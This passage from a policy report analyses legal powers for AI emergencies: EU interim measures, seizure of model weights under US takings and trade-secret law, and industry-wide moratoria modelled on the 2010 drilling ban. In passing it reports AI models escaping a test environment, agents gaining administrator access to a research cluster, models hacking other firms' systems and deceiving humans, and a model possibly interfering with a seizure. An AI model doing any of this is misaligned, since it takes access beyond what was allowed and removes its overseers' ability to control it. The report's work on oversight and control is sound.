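Requiring the board's agreement can cause delay. When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the board did not exist yet, so the Commission used its ordinary powers and sent X a request for information within a week. For an AI model, a duty to inform the board at once and get its agreement within a few days would probably be a better balance.

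### Is a product-safety power fast enough?

On paper, the interim power is fast enough for most dangers, and a similar power has worked quickly. On 22 April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a feature of TikTok Lite that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the feature in the EU two days later and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back. The Commission never had to issue the order. An AI company with a large European business might well give in as quickly.

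The AI Office also starts with more information than an American regulator would. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to report serious incidents within fixed deadlines, such as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Office can also ask about a model long before an incident.

Reports help only if companies send them, and Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. A team of that size could probably check one urgent claim in a few days, but not several at once while also reviewing more than 30 companies'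 answers. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the Office needs more resources and political support.

The ordinary procedure is much too slow for an attack under way, but it suits a slower danger. A capability with a 10% chance of causing disaster in a year has about a 5% chance of doing so during a six-month investigation. Under the invented costs used earlier to illustrate Posner's formula, that risk would easily justify switching off one dangerous function, but not a full shutdown. The Commission could ask the provider to take that function offline while it investigated the rest.

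### A gap or a protection?

The EU's lawmakers did not design the AI Act around shutdowns. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the full-shutdown requirement in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, went well beyond anything the Act's negotiators considered.

There is a good argument for leaving it that way. An official who must identify a breach and give reasons will find it harder to punish a company for its politics. The Commission also cannot declare an emergency to gain new powers and then renew it for decades, as US presidents do. Britain's emergency statute lets ministers do almost anything, but only for 30 days at a time. The AI Act's powers are much narrower, so it is less alarming that they are permanent.

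But officials who lack a suitable power tend to use one meant for another purpose. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority had real privacy concerns, including the lack of age checks. A government that feared a cyberattack could use privacy law in the same way, much as the US government used export law in June, but the order would then depend on questions that had little to do with the danger.

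The lack of a separate emergency power therefore seems to be mostly a protection once a model is on the market, because the interim measures already allow a quick response, but it leaves a gap while a model is still in the laboratory. The EU could close most of this gap by stating that the Commission may pause a test for a few weeks at a time once a model has escaped, with quick access to a judge. The same amendment could set an end date for interim measures.

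## Seizing model weights: legal authority, compensation and whether it would work

The Center for AI Policy's model bill would let the government seize model weights so that a company cannot restart a dangerous model. The EU's rules and the main bills in Congress do not include this power. But "seizure" can mean several measures, and some of them would not prevent a restart.

### Four meanings of seizure

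| Measure | What happens to the weights | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The company keeps the files but may not delete or alter them | Loss of evidence, or of a model that later proves safe |
| Supervised lock | The files stay in place, but nobody can load them without an outsider's consent | Secret use of a suspended model, or theft from a company with weak security |
| Removal | Officials take or erase every usable copy | A developer who would break a lock |
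| Government use | An agency takes a copy and runs it | A shortage of something the government needs |

Preserving the weights is enough if the company will obey a suspension, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve them. To lock the weights, engineers could encrypt the files and split the key between the company and a court, so that neither could load the model alone. Removing the weights is much harder because officials have to find every copy.

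Government use does not make the model safer. The company may keep its own copy and continue selling access while an agency runs a second copy, perhaps with fewer safeguards.

### Authority from Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a nationwide strike, because he believed a stoppage would endanger national defence. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power.

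One title of the Defense Production Act of 1950 already let the government requisition property for defence, but Truman's lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Officials would probably bypass a slow seizure power over AI in the same way.

Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Truman was in that position because Congress had rejected a power to seize plants during strikes in a 1947 debate. Congress has not rejected a power to seize weights, so a president who took them today would have a somewhat better argument than Truman did. Fisher notes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that only two of the six justices in the majority insisted on specific authority for a seizure. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, however, a president who seized weights over the kind of risk it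 covers would be in Truman's position, because of the act's exclusivity clause.

Mark and Scher expect that agencies will need new legislation for any major power over AI. A search warrant is the main exception. If a judge finds probable cause that model weights are evidence of a crime, agents can seize or copy the storage that holds them. A warrant would therefore not work against a developer whose model was dangerous but who had committed no crime.

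### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress has let four of the Defense Production Act's seven titles lapse, including the one on requisitioning property. Title I, which is still in force, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials gave the company until that Friday to accept their terms and warned that they might otherwise use its software without its agreement.

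Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thinks the government's power to compel Anthropic under the Act depends on whether the Pentagon wanted an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, the Act's broad wording on allocation would slightly favour the government. A model retrained without safeguards would look much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government demand. No court had to decide, because President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Barnes, 2026, *Trump Orders Government to Stop Using Anthropic After Pentagon Standoff*).

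The threat concerned government use and would have removed restrictions from a model. Using the Act to restrict access to a dangerous model would be harder to justify. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Congress meant the Act to boost the supply of critical goods, not to regulate AI. Bullock and colleagues are less convinced that the Act excludes safety rules. They suggest that the government could allocate chips only to companies that met safety conditions, but say this would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before it. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, although Rozenshtein notes that the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

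A 1942 order offers some support for the broad reading. The War Production Board used similar wartime powers to close the country's nonessential gold mines, but it did so to free miners and machinery for more useful metals such as copper. By analogy, a president might move chips from a chatbot to defence work, which is different from locking up a model because it is dangerous.

The Act may not be available, because when Rozenshtein wrote in February, it was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

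### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Weights probably count as property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that companies protect weights mainly as trade secrets, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment.

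A government that takes possession of private property usually has to pay the owner. In 1943 the US government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices agreed that this was a taking, even though it lasted less than six months, but they disagreed about who should bear the mine's operating losses of $36,128.96. Four thought the government should bear such losses in full, and four would have awarded nothing. Justice Reed would have covered only the losses that government control had added, and the company received $2,241.26.

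*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the same principle to movable goods. A federal programme made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Court held that the government had to pay, and that it could not make giving up raisins a condition of selling the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto*, which let the government attach conditions to a pesticide permit, partly because raisins are "a healthy snack" and not dangerous. The government would argue that an AI model is more like a pesticide than like raisins, and the company would argue the opposite. The government's argument seems stronger if the model can help someone build a weapon.

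The government usually owes no compensation when it closes a business without taking possession of it. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied compensation to gold mines that had been under a War Production Board closure order for more than two and a half years, because the government had not occupied or used them. An ordinary suspension of a hosted model looks much like that kind of closure.

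A supervised lock is harder to classify because the company keeps the files but loses control of them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), arguing against a proposed 50% levy on AI firms, calls control over use one of the key elements of property, which would help the company claim compensation. *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* argues that the government owes payment when it uses property as a building block in a public project, but a locked model is not used that way. *TakeTok*, an article on banning apps, finds little case law on compensation for national-security bans on software.

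The government may also owe nothing for property it destroys in an emergency. On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, the US Army blew up terminals owned by three oil companies. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the Court denied payment for the terminals because the Army had destroyed them to keep them from the enemy rather than taking them for its own use. The government had already paid for the fuel and vehicles. Two justices dissented, arguing that the public should bear a loss suffered for the common good.

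*Caltex* was about war, but the Court also relied on peacetime examples, such as pulling down houses to stop a fire. It retold a story about the Lord Mayor of London in 1666, who refused to have forty wooden houses demolished for fear of being held responsible, after which half the city burned. An official who erased a model while thieves were copying it could reasonably cite the case, but it would be much weaker support for erasing a model that might become dangerous next year.

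Together, these cases create a bad incentive, because the government may owe nothing if it destroys a model in an emergency but a great deal if it keeps the model intact in its own custody. A seizure law should therefore require at least as much compensation for mistaken destruction as for mistaken custody. The money should come from the Treasury, not the agency's budget, so that officials do not hesitate as the Lord Mayor did.

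Compensation would depend heavily on whether the company could otherwise have used the model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model earns $20 million a day and costs $12 million a day to run. If officials held it for 30 days, the lost use might be worth $240 million. If a valid suspension already barred the company from running it, the lost use might be worth almost nothing. A leak from government custody would cost the company far more, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public.

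Musser recommends letting companies take compensation claims to arbitration first, as pesticide makers had to in *Monsanto*. If the law gave companies no way to claim payment, a court might strike all of it down, as an appeals court did with a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas.

### A procedure from trade-secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains the nearest working procedure for seizing digital files quickly. A company that believes someone has stolen its secrets can ask a federal judge for a seizure order *ex parte*, meaning without telling the other side. The table sets out the rules in the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* and how a law on weights could adapt them:

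| Step | Stolen trade secrets | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The holder would evade or disobey an ordinary order | The developer would defy a suspension or could not secure the files |
| Urgency | Immediate and irreparable injury | A specified grave harm before a hearing could take place |
| Balance | Harm to the owner outweighs harm to the holder, and substantially outweighs harm to third parties | Danger to the public outweighs harm to the developer, and substantially outweighs harm to users such as hospitals |
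| Merits | The owner will probably prove theft of a secret | The government will probably prove the danger that justified the suspension |
| Target | The holder has actual possession, and the application describes the material and, where possible, its location | The application lists each version of the model and each data centre, including those of cloud companies |
| Secrecy | The holder would hide, move or destroy the material if warned, and the owner has not publicised the request | The same; otherwise the developer gets a hearing first |
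| Custody | The court holds the material, normally offline and out of both sides' reach | A neutral custodian holds the files or part of the key, and no agency may run the model |
| Hearing | Within seven days, with the burden of proof on the owner | Within seven days, with the burden of proof on the government |
| Mistakes | The owner posts security and pays damages | The Treasury pays damages |

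The rule on possession needs the biggest change. Lau (2017) explains in *Trade Secret Seizure Best Practices*, a guide for federal judges, that the rule protects third parties, such as a company whose server holds somebody else's stolen files. Frontier developers often keep their weights on a cloud company's machines, so the rule could block seizure of the main copies. A law on seizing weights would have to cover cloud companies while protecting their other customers' data.

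The Act also forbids copying the material before the hearing, so officers may have to remove the hardware. In a shared data centre, that could cut off unrelated businesses. Encrypting the files in place would do less damage, and the Act already lets people with an interest in the material ask for encryption.

The secrecy requirement could become too easy to meet. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) advises applicants to show that the other side has the computer skills to hide or spread the files. Every AI developer has those skills, so a judge should also require evidence that the developer in question intends to use them that way.

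The applicant for a seizure is not allowed to take part in it. Federal officers carry it out, and any technical expert must be independent of the applicant. If the same rules applied to model weights, neither the agency that sought the order nor any agency that might want to use the model could have access to the files.

### Whether officials could find every copy

Lau warns that experts may miss some material because they have so little time to learn what they are looking for. The guide suggests a team large enough to finish within eight hours. A frontier developer may have backups in several countries, earlier versions saved during training, compressed versions and copies at partner companies. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

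If a developer has 20 copies of the weights and the team has an independent 98% chance of finding each one, the team has only about a 67% chance of finding them all. A missed copy might be enough for a thief or for secret research, though it would not let the company quietly reopen a service with millions of users, since that takes a great many chips. The company would also still have its code, data and engineers, so it could train a similar model.

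Seizure can do even less about published weights, because other people already have copies. It could still be useful when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model and has ignored an order not to.

### Dangerous models in government hands

Taking the weights also moves the risk of theft to the government. Lau recommends a custodian with security at least as good as the owner's, but few courts or contractors could match a frontier developer. Intelligence agencies might, though they lose secrets too. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017. Other attackers then used one of them in the WannaCry malware outbreak, which disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts.

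Officials might also want to use a model they had seized. A model too dangerous to sell because it can break into computers would be valuable to an intelligence agency, and the threat against Anthropic showed how much the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. An emergency seizure law should therefore forbid any government use of the model and require a record, which the judge can inspect, of every attempt to load it. If the government wants the model, it should request it under a separate law and pay for it.

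Deleting model weights avoids the problem of custody. Bullock and colleagues describe settlements in which the Federal Trade Commission got companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. But deletion is permanent and destroys evidence.

### If the developer might defy a suspension

The best argument for seizure is that a suspension leaves the weights with the developer, who may ignore the order. A fine may be smaller than the revenue the developer would lose by complying, and officials could struggle to detect a developer using a suspended model only for its own research. By the time they did, the harm might be irreversible.

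A large American company seems unlikely to openly defy a seizure order. In June, Anthropic shut down two models within hours of receiving an order with a doubtful legal basis. A failing company with little to lose might defy one, as might an employee with access to the files. The model itself could also interfere with a seizure. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

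A supervised lock would deal with most of these cases, provided the outside part of the key was on a separate system and no unlocked copies remained. It would also leave the files intact if the alarm proved false. Removal could then be reserved for developers who had tried to break the lock or hidden a copy. A judge who had already approved the lock would know the case and could authorise removal within hours.

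## General moratoria: stopping a whole industry after a warning or an accident

Suspending or seizing one developer's model leaves its competitors free to carry on. A general moratorium stops them too, even if they have done nothing wrong, so the government needs a reason that applies to every company.

### When it makes sense to stop everyone

One possible reason to stop a whole industry is that its companies share a danger. If developers train their models in similar ways and an accident at one of them comes from the method, the others are probably exposed as well. There was some evidence of this by September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. These similar failures suggest a common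 weakness, but if each developer had made a different mistake in setting up its tests, a separate order to each would have been enough.

The race between companies can also be the danger. Suppose a developer thinks its next model needs six more months of safety work, while a rival plans to release a similar one in two months. Suspending only the first company would just change which one releases first. Neither has much reason to stop alone, even if both would prefer that everyone stopped. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. It quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. An American law could meet the part of these conditions that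 concerns American companies.

### The 2010 drilling moratorium

The closest tested precedent comes from offshore oil. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Federal law lets the Interior Department suspend offshore operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to people or the environment. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar used that power to stop drilling for six months in water deeper than 500 feet.

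The order halted 33 rigs. Wells already producing oil kept operating, and BP could continue drilling the relief wells that sealed Macondo in September.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued, and on 22 June 2010 Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why one blowout showed that every deepwater rig was dangerous. Inspectors had checked 29 of the rigs since the explosion and found violations on only two. The department's safety report discussed the difficulties of drilling below 1,000 feet but never mentioned the moratorium's 500-foot limit. It also wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed only the report's safety recommendations.

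Salazar issued a new moratorium on 12 July, 20 days after losing in court. It ran until 30 November and defined the banned rigs by their equipment instead of the depth of the water, though it covered mostly the same ones. The department gave much better reasons this time. It doubted the reliability of blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well that is out of control, and companies had no proven way to contain a deepwater blowout. Macondo had also tied up the ships and equipment needed to clean up another spill, so a second blowout would have been worse than usual even if the most careful operator caused it, which was a reason to stop every operator.

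An AI regulator could make a similar argument if the few specialists able to trace an escaped model were already tracing one. It would need to say so in the order and explain why the limit it chose matched the danger.

Salazar lifted the ban on 12 October, seven weeks early, after the department had written stricter safety rules. Companies still had to show that they could contain a blowout before drilling the kind of well that had been banned. The department approved the first such well on 28 February 2011, so the stoppage lasted about nine months in practice.

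Feldman held the department in contempt for reissuing the ban, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012 because his injunction had covered only the May order. Unless the law bars renewal, a government that loses in court can revise its reasons and impose nearly the same moratorium again.

### What the drilling ban cost

Federal economists estimated in September 2010 that the ban would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and reduce spending on drilling by $1.8 billion. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, had estimated that the region would lose $2.1 billion and about 8,000 jobs. An earlier Interior Department estimate was about 23,000 jobs, but many operators kept their crews on while they waited.

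The spill cost BP about $65 billion. With that figure and the federal estimate, the formula adapted from Posner implies that the ban was worth its cost if the chance of another such disaster during those six months was above about 2.7%. That is roughly one chance in 1,200 for each of the 33 rigs. These figures are crude, since some of the lost spending was only postponed and BP's costs included fines.

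The formula also holds only if the moratorium removed the risk. If drilling had resumed with the same equipment and rules, the ban would only have postponed the next blowout. The new rules and containment systems made the delay useful. In January 2011 a national commission concluded that the causes of the disaster were systemic and might well recur without major reform. That finding supports Salazar's decision, though he did not have it in May 2010.

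### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have let officials order an industry-wide halt, which they would probably have had to defend in court much as Salazar did. A newer proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would have Congress impose the halt itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September.

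As Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it, the bill does two separate things:

- It permanently bans building or deploying superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It pauses work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

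After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

The bill is ordinary legislation, although its sponsors describe an emergency. No official would have to find that a danger exists, because the pause would start when the law takes effect. That would make it harder to challenge than Salazar's. A court can set aside an agency's order for poor reasoning, but it usually upholds an economic law if Congress could have had any rational basis for it. Companies would have to rely on constitutional arguments, such as free speech objections to a ban that covers published research.

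The drawback is that Congress might take months to pass a pause after an accident, and just as long to correct one that was too broad. The bill could therefore address a danger that lawmakers already see, but it would do little to help a president respond to a new one overnight.

Its definitions would also cause trouble. Stan's summary of the text compares AI with humans but does not specify which humans. A leading model may already outperform an average adult on most written tasks while falling short of the best specialists. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, used an even looser test, covering systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Roll Call reports a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans. Several existing models have done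 that in experiments.

Vague wording matters more than usual here because people who break the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. Courts can strike down a criminal law if it is unclear what the law forbids.

The early summary also has the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but it does not mention that such a permanent step needs a judge's prior approval.

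Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group concerned about the risks of superintelligence, told Roll Call it wanted "a more measured approach".

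### Enforcing a halt through computing power

A limit on computing power has an advantage over a limit on abilities, which is that a company knows before it starts whether a training run will cross the line. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Reaching 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 290,000 days of work by one chip:

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
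|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | about 9½ months |
| 100 | about 8 years |

A run on 10,000 chips is hard to hide, because it needs a large building, a lot of electricity and usually a cloud company that keeps records. But at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs only about $14 million. Many companies could afford that, so inspectors would have to watch far more than the five or so largest developers.

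A fixed threshold also weakens over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held, by the end of a two-year pause developers could match a 10²⁵-operation model with an eighth as much computing power and stay within the law. The department would need authority to lower the threshold, an authority the FRONTIER Act does not give its regulator.

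The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes a more direct control, under which large clusters of advanced chips would shut down unless they received regular signals from an authorised server. A government could then enforce a moratorium by withholding the signals. Most chips already in use would need replacing or modifying first, and anyone who broke into the server could switch off much of the industry. The institute's moratorium would be narrower than Sanders and Casar's, covering future systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves.

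Other proposals restrict the supply of computing power. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill, U.S. Senate (2026), to stop construction of new AI data centres. Existing centres could still train models, so the bill would slow growth without stopping current work. It would also ban AI chip exports to countries without comparable protections, according to his office's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

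### Exempting safety work

A ban on all work would stop the research needed to lift the ban safely. The Interior Department allowed BP to drill relief wells, although they used the same kind of rig as the banned wells and carried some of the same risks. The AI equivalent is retraining a model to repair it.

The early summary of the Sanders-Casar bill lists no exemption for safety research. A good exemption would be hard to write, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a company could describe most of its research as safety work. Exempting specific activities would be easier. Developers could be allowed to test and study existing models freely. They could also be allowed to retrain those models to fix a named fault, if they first registered the plan and the computing power they intended to use.

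### How a pause ends

Ending a moratorium on a fixed date is simple, but the work may not be finished by then. Ending it only when a condition is met avoids that problem, but someone has to decide when the condition has been met.

| Moratorium | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling, July 2010 order | 30 November 2010, or an earlier decision to lift it | The Interior Secretary |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | A new law that expressly ends it | Congress and the president |
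| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | A fully staffed department and clear safety rules | Mainly the new department |

The data-centre bill is the strictest. Its ban would last until a later law expressly ended it, a requirement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A minority in the Senate could therefore keep the ban in place indefinitely by blocking that law, even if the danger had passed.

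The condition in the Sanders-Casar bill could take years to meet. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau took a year to open and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. "Fully staffed" is an especially poor test, since few departments fill every post. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave jobs empty, and senators could prolong it by refusing to confirm nominees.

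A pause that lasts until new rules are ready can go on for years. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials exempted some projects, but the pause lasted more than three years. The government lifted it in December 2017, once it had a new review process.

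A better law would name the few things that must exist before training resumes, such as a published test for each specified danger and a team able to run it. It could also end the pause by a set date unless Congress voted to extend it. Developers could then restart one at a time once they passed the tests, as the oil companies did in 2011.

### What six weeks buys

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued.

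The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the 42 days.

A six-week halt by the whole industry would not necessarily gain the same two or three days, because when one company waits, its rivals keep training and it can use the time and idle chips for other research. An industry-wide halt would stop the rivals' progress and, if the law covered smaller experiments, much of the research too.

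A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *T* be the length of the halt, *s* the share of the industry's progress that stops, and *r* the share of the lost progress that companies recover afterwards by working faster. The postponement is

*T* × *s* × (1 − *r*).

With invented values of 80% for *s* and 50% for *r*, a six-week halt postpones dangerous capabilities by about 17 days, and a six-month halt by about 73 days. If small experiments continue everywhere and *s* is only 30%, a six-week halt postpones them by about six days. The delay depends much more on what the ban covers than on how many companies announce a halt.

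The delay to the next model is also an incomplete measure of a moratorium's benefit. Six weeks spent separating a test environment from the internet could prevent an escape even if the next model arrived only two days later than it otherwise would have. A much longer halt would achieve little if nobody used it to make anything safer.

### What the public supports

Polls show considerable support for a pause, but the level depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, YouGov told Americans about an open letter that more than 1,000 technologists and executives had recently signed, and asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported it. Mentioning the signatories probably raised that figure, and "some kinds" let people imagine whichever kind worried them. The research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause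 on AI research that spring and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

Support was lower, at half, in the September 2026 poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. The surveys were different, so the fall from 69% does not establish that concern declined. None of these figures measures how people would vote on a pause that might last three years, or one that China had not joined.

### Foreign rivals, hidden work and the rush afterwards

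The most common objection is that a pause in the United States would let China catch up. The day before the Sanders-Casar bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them. Supporters can answer that a pause would also slow foreign developers who learn from the outputs of American models, and that limits on chip exports would slow them further. The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause lasts. If the best foreign developer were nine months behind, a six-week pause would preserve most of the American lead, while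 a three-year pause would probably eliminate it. A law could reduce that risk by starting with a short pause and making any extension depend on what other countries were doing.

Research is easier to hide than large training runs. A company could obey the limit on computing power and still run thousands of small experiments to find better training methods. An employee might report a secret training run in return for legal protection, but small experiments would often be legal, and banning them would require inspectors to examine ordinary computer work at universities and start-ups. A moratorium can realistically stop the largest training runs and slow other AI work.

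The more those methods improve during the pause, the greater the danger of a rush when it ends. Companies would also have more chips and plans ready, and they might all start on the same day. They could then make a year's worth of progress in a few months, leaving regulators less time to react than if there had been no pause. Charters would let the department stagger the restarts if it had enough staff to judge each application. If it had too few, companies could ask a court to force decisions, as oil companies did in February 2011, when Feldman ordered the Interior Department to rule on five delayed drilling permits within 30 days.
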